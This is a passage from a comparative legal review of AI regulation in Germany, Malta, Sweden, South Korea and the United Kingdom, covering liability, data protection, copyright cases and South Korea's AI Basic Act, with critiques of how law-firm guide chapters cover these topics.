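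Self-driving cars show how a specific rule can simplify liability. Since 2021, German law has allowed cars without a human driver in designated areas, provided that a remote supervisor can intervene. The car's owner is strictly liable for accidents, so an injured pedestrian does not have to work out whether the software failed. The owner and the manufacturer may still argue about who ultimately pays.

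### Personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, including to train AI. Asking millions of people for consent is rarely practical. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that a company may rely on its "legitimate interests" instead. The company must identify a specific interest, show that it needs the data for that interest, and weigh the interest against people's rights.

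A German court soon applied this test. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train AI on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, and a consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it. The court refused on 23 May 2025, but this was an emergency ruling and does not settle the case. Hamburg's data protection authority doubted that Meta had done enough to remove identifying details.

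It is hard to remove one person's data from a trained model. Companies prefer to filter the output instead, but German regulators have not confirmed that this is enough. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, using the model may also be unlawful, so Bird & Bird advises deployers to ask suppliers where the training data came from.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the article can apply even if a person formally takes the decision, provided that the machine's output was decisive.

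Article 22 probably applies to the hiring software in the American example if recruiters simply follow its scores when deciding whom to interview. The employer would then need a justification, such as explicit consent, and would have to explain the software's logic and let applicants contest the result before a human. German applicants therefore already have rights similar to those that Colorado will introduce in January 2027. Germany's equal treatment law also makes the employer liable for discrimination, whether the software is its own or a supplier's. The works council may also have a say in how the company uses the software.

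By May 2026 no German data protection authority had completed an enforcement action against an AI provider. Several had begun investigating ChatGPT in 2023, and Bird & Bird's 2025 chapter described those investigations as continuing. The 2026 chapter adds that OpenAI opened its European headquarters in Ireland in February 2024, so the Irish regulator became responsible and effectively took over the German investigations.

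German constitutional law places a further limit on the state. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed automated analysis of police data. Under the ruling, a legislature must give a stronger justification for more powerful analysis.

### Intellectual property

In the United States, whether AI training infringes copyright depends on fair use. Germany has a specific rule, based on a 2019 EU directive. Anyone may copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. For material online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Many websites use a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs should avoid. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners cannot opt out of.

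The leading case began when the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had copied one of his images to build a dataset for AI training. A Hamburg court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research exception, but suggested that an opt-out in ordinary language might be valid. Kneschke lost his appeal in December 2025. The Higher Regional Court held that the general exception applied too, because the opt-out in a stock agency's terms of service was not, in its view, machine-readable by the standards of 2021.

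The appeal court tied this test to the technology available at the time of copying. A developer who ignored the same wording today would have a weaker defence, since language models can read terms of service. The court also said the general exception covers training generative models. Bird & Bird treats this as confirmed, subject to the EU's Court of Justice. But the copying in dispute was for a dataset, so the ruling is stronger authority on collecting material than on training.

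GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich because ChatGPT reproduced protected song lyrics. The first-instance court found infringement and rejected the text and data mining defence, reasoning that the model had memorised the lyrics and not merely analysed them. A developer may thus copy works lawfully for training and still infringe copyright if the works can be recovered from the model.

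*Like Company v Google*, which was pending before the Court of Justice in May 2026, could settle much of this for the whole EU. The questions include whether training a language model counts as copying, whether the exception covers it, and who is liable when a user's prompt produces protected text.

In 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf refused to ban a comic-style picture that someone had made with AI from a photograph of a dog. The picture kept only the dog in its pose, which copyright does not protect, and changed the photograph's perspective, lighting and textures. Copyright protects AI output only if a person's free and creative choices shaped it and the AI served as a tool. Patent law is less strict, and in June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice accepted that an applicant may name as the inventor a person who merely influenced the AI system.

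### Malta and Sweden under the same regulation

Malta chose its authorities before Germany did. In 2025 it put the Malta Digital Innovation Authority in charge and gave its data protection commissioner sensitive areas such as biometrics, policing and migration. Sweden plans to divide the work among nine authorities, coordinated by its post and telecoms regulator. The law needed to do this was still a proposal in May 2026, according to the law firm Gernandt & Danielsson in the Chambers chapter on Sweden. A company that sells one system in all three countries has the same duties under the AI Act in each, but may deal with quite different kinds of regulator.

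Member states can also decide whether to use the exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition. Maltese police need a magistrate's warrant, but in an emergency they can act first and seek approval within 24 hours. The AI Act requires independent authorisation and sets the 24-hour limit, although Ganado presents these rules as a Maltese safeguard. Malta chose to give the task to magistrates. Sweden is preparing legislation to let its police and security service use the technology. Bird & Bird describes the general ban and its exceptions but doesn't explain how Germany intends to use them.

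The differences are greater in liability, where the withdrawn directive would have brought national laws closer together. In Malta, a user cannot escape liability for negligence by arguing that nobody could understand how the system worked. In Sweden, someone who has no contract with the person responsible and suffers a purely financial loss can generally recover it only if there was a crime. A business that loses money because it relied on a stranger's faulty AI system may therefore recover nothing. Sweden planned to bring its new product liability rules into force on 9 December 2026, while Malta had not yet adopted its own by May.

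Neither country had any notable court rulings on AI and copyright. Both have the same text and data mining exceptions as Germany, and their courts will probably look abroad for guidance on them. Since September 2025, Sweden's music rights society, STIM, has offered AI companies a licence to train on music, which gives them a practical alternative to litigation.

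## The South Korean and British chapters: a new AI statute and reliance on existing regulators

South Korea's general AI statute, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. The United Kingdom has no such statute and leaves AI to its existing regulators. Both countries still rely mainly on older law for liability.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee wrote the South Korean chapter in both 2025 and 2026, using the title "AI Framework Act", another translation of the law's name. The 2025 chapter describes a law passed by parliament in December 2024 that still lacked detailed rules. By the time of the 2026 chapter, the government had issued a presidential decree and five sets of guidelines. The firm considers the rules complete "for all practical purposes", although the official notices defining the main regulated categories were not yet in force.

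The Act leaves most AI systems unregulated. Its main duties concern generative AI and high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and operates in a listed field. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten fields, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, school assessment, and decisions about individuals such as hiring and lending. The government can add others by decree.

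A business must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, the main regulator, to confirm. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, a business with a high-impact system must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. It must also try to assess the system's effect on basic rights. The assessment itself is not compulsory, but public bodies must give priority to products that have had one.

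Providers of high-impact or generative AI must tell users beforehand that a product uses it. Generative output must have a label that people or machines can read, and realistic deepfakes must have one that users will clearly recognise. Artists may place the label where it does not spoil the work. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must also assess and reduce risks and report to the ministry.

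The Act applies to activity abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if its users or revenue exceed a set threshold. The representative submits safety reports and handles requests to confirm whether a system is high-impact.

Fines can reach 30 million won, or about $21,000. In 2025 Bae, Kim & Lee mentioned them only for companies that ignore an order to correct a violation. Future of Privacy Forum also lists failing to notify users and failing to appoint a domestic representative as grounds, so a company could be fined without first receiving an order.

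The Act's duties already apply, but the ministry is not yet imposing fines. It promised a guidance period of at least a year from January 2026, with investigations only in exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. Fines could begin in late January 2027. Bae, Kim & Lee uses "grace period" both for this guidance period and for the year between the Act's promulgation and its taking effect, which may confuse readers.

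### How much the Act owes to Europe

In the introduction to the 2026 Chambers guide, Bird & Bird cites the Korean law as evidence of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread to other countries. The Korean and EU laws attach similar duties to sensitive uses such as hiring and credit. Both have transparency rules for synthetic content, extra duties for the most powerful models, and jurisdiction over foreign companies. Bae, Kim & Lee also sees a shared framework but considers the burden lighter in Korea.

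Unlike the EU's law, the Korean Act bans no uses at all and requires no conformity assessment before sale.

The Korean and EU laws differ most in their penalties. The EU's maximum fine of 7% of worldwide turnover is for banned uses, and most other breaches carry up to 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $1 billion could therefore be fined $30 million in Europe for breaking the rules on high-risk systems, which is more than a thousand times the Korean maximum.

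The Act is also an industrial policy. In the amended text translated by KLRI (2026), a Korean state research institute, 17 articles deal with developing AI technology and industry and ten with ethics and trust. 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, says the Act mixes European and American models and leans towards promoting industry. Korean legislators introduced an earlier AI bill in 2021, the year the European Commission proposed its AI Act and three years before the EU adopted it.

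Bird & Bird's claim is therefore reasonable for the Act's categories and duties but weak for its enforcement. The firm also says that South Korea enacted the law in early 2026, but the law was promulgated a year earlier and took effect in early 2026.

### Liability, personal data and intellectual property in South Korea

In 2025 Bae, Kim & Lee wrote that there was "no debate yet" about liability for damage caused by AI. The firm's 2026 chapter discusses the subject at length, although the law has barely changed. Product liability may cover AI built into a product, while a claim over an AI service will more likely depend on negligence or breach of contract. The AI Basic Act gives injured people no new right to compensation, but the firm expects the Act's duties to become a benchmark for whether a company took proper care. If courts agree, damages may be a greater risk than fines for a company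 that ignores the Act.

The Personal Information Protection Commission has been the most active Korean regulator on AI. Like its European counterparts, it accepts that a company may have a legitimate interest in training AI on publicly available personal data, subject to safeguards. A company that wants to reuse its customers' data must check that training is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. It can also agree on safeguards in advance with the commission and may then be exempt from sanctions. Parliament is considering a bill that would expressly allow the use of personal data for AI development.

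In February 2025 the commission announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible privacy violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Neither of Bae, Kim & Lee's chapters mentions this.

People can ask for an explanation or human review of a fully automated decision, and can reject one that materially affects their rights. Both chapters say that the right not to be subject to such decisions "will become effective from 15 March 2024". Both editions appeared after that date, so the firm probably copied the sentence from an older text.

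The hiring software in the earlier American and German examples would be high-impact AI in South Korea. Bae, Kim & Lee says that any business using AI for recruitment must meet the Act's requirements. But the Act regulates businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. According to Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), someone who only uses AI output in their own content is a user, not a regulated business. An employer that buys software only for its own recruitment may also count as a user, and most of the duties would then fall on the vendor.

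Korean copyright law has a four-factor fair use rule much like the American one, so Korea is closer to the United States than to Germany on AI training. No Korean court has yet decided whether such training qualifies as fair use. Three broadcasters sued the internet company Naver in January 2025 for training its models on their news. The culture ministry advises developers to get permission where they can.

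As in the United States, copyright can protect a person's selection and arrangement of AI output. The 2026 chapter adds the example of "AI Wife of Suro", a work registered as a compilation of AI-generated images.

### What the 2026 South Korean chapter misses

A foreign company that relied on the 2026 chapter would not learn that it may need a domestic representative or how large the fines are. The 2025 guide included both points. The one about representatives was in a shorter article by another Seoul firm, Lee & Ko.

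The chapter also omits an amendment promulgated on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. Further provisions took effect on 21 July, according to the business newspaper 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Public bodies must now consider AI products and services first when buying, and the state must support groups at a disadvantage in using AI.

Bae, Kim & Lee saw a trend towards separate AI laws for particular sectors. However, the journalist 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that on 6 November the presidential council on AI strategy decided the government would first amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws. Defence and security, which the Act excludes, will still get their own statute.

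The rules have also turned out to be less complete than the firm suggested in May. Ten days after the council's decision, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported criticism that it was unclear who had which duties. Critics also said there were too few procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acts by itself and causes harm. The article cites Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee.

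### British principles and regulators

The British government set out its approach in a 2023 White Paper, which Burges Salmon explains in the 2025 Chambers chapter. Existing regulators apply existing law to AI, guided by five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The principles are not binding, so a regulator can punish a company only for breaking some other law. The leading regulators are the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for personal data, Ofcom for communications, the Financial Conduct Authority for financial services, and the Competition and Markets Authority. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans may have to satisfy at least two of them and comply with the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination.

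Burges Salmon thought the British government might publish an AI bill during 2025 and expected binding rules for the most capable models at some point. CMS, which took over the chapter, reports in the 2026 guide that the government has no plans for an overarching AI statute. It says the AI Security Institute, a government body, scrutinises the most advanced systems more closely, but CMS does not identify any legal power behind that scrutiny.

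Parliament has passed narrower laws instead. It is now a crime to create or request a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent, even if nobody shares the image. CMS covers this and the law on compensation in more depth than its predecessor did. Burges Salmon is more useful on the regulators because it names 12 and describes their guidance.

### Liability in the United Kingdom

CMS expects contracts to settle most disputes about harm from AI. Without a contract, the claimant usually has to prove negligence. An employer is normally liable for wrongs its staff commit at work, but CMS thinks this rule fits AI poorly because an AI system is not legally a person. CMS prefers a non-delegable duty, under which an organisation remains responsible for certain tasks whoever or whatever carries them out.

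Professionals may be negligent if they rely on AI without checking its output, and possibly if they fail to use a tool that would have helped. A court would ask whether a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did, and could reject that opinion if it had no logical basis.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it covers only "goods" and electricity. English courts have generally not treated software as goods unless it comes on a physical medium. Someone injured by a defective robot could therefore claim under the act, while someone harmed by a downloaded AI program would probably have to prove negligence. The EU's revised directive removes this distinction. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing the British rules, but CMS estimates that a change would take about three years.

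Britain has a separate rule for self-driving cars, under which the insurer pays the victim first. Germany instead makes the owner strictly liable, and South Korea keeps the driver's existing liability. Most of the wider British framework for these cars will not start until the second half of 2027.

### Personal data and intellectual property in the United Kingdom

The largest change between the two British chapters concerns automated decisions. Burges Salmon described the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions, which the UK had kept after Brexit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this restriction for decisions made from 5 February 2026, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

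A British employer can now let software alone reject job applicants in more situations than a German one can. The British employer must tell applicants about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. Discrimination remains unlawful, but Burges Salmon reports that a 2024 ICO audit of recruitment tool providers found that some tools filtered out candidates with protected characteristics.

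The leading case on patents is *Thaler v Comptroller-General*. Stephen Thaler named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor in two applications, and in 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that an inventor must be a natural person. Burges Salmon notes that the case concerned the formalities of registration, and that Thaler might have succeeded if he had named himself. Korean courts have also rejected DABUS as an inventor, and Thaler's appeal was before the South Korean Supreme Court in May 2026.

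CMS adds *Emotional Perception*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on whether neural networks can be patented. The court held that a neural network is a computer program, which cannot be patented as such. But it replaced the old British test with the European Patent Office's approach, under which an invention that uses hardware can pass the first stage and must then make a technical contribution.

The UK allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so commercial developers have less freedom than in Germany. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception like the EU's, with an opt-out for copyright owners. The proposal met strong opposition, and in May 2026 CMS described the question as unresolved.

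*Getty Images v Stability AI*, which was pending when Burges Salmon wrote its chapter, settled little of the law it was expected to clarify. Getty, a picture agency, claimed that Stability AI had copied millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claims about training because it had not shown that the training took place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected its remaining copyright claim, that the model itself was an infringing copy, but found limited trade mark infringement where generated images reproduced Getty's watermarks.

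The legality of training a model in the UK therefore remains unsettled. The Getty decision contrasts with the Munich ruling against OpenAI on memorised song lyrics. Getty later got permission to appeal, which CMS does not mention, so readers should check for a newer judgment before relying on this one.

### What the 2026 British chapter misses

CMS presents the ICO's £7.5 million fine against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, as an important precedent. CMS leaves out the appeals, which Burges Salmon had described a year earlier. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it thought the ICO lacked jurisdiction. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. CMS is therefore right about the reach of British data protection law but wrong to treat the fine as settled.

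The "growing body" of decisions is also smaller than it sounds. CMS gives examples in only three of its six clusters, and only *Getty* and *Emotional Perception* are newer than the 2025 edition. The firm's separate Trends and Developments article adds recent rulings about lawyers who cited cases that AI had invented.

CMS takes its definition of AI from a consultation paper by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce issued its final statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026, two months after the chapter appeared, and that statement is now the best starting point for liability questions. On 9 October, the senior judges of England and Wales published a position statement on their own use of AI, as CMS reported.

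Northern Ireland may be the most serious omission for companies that sell products. Some EU product law still applies there under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on the region's trade, and EU AI Act rules took effect there in November 2026. CMS discusses the act only as a concern for British organisations that operate or sell in Europe, but a company that sells only within the United Kingdom may now have to comply with part of the act.
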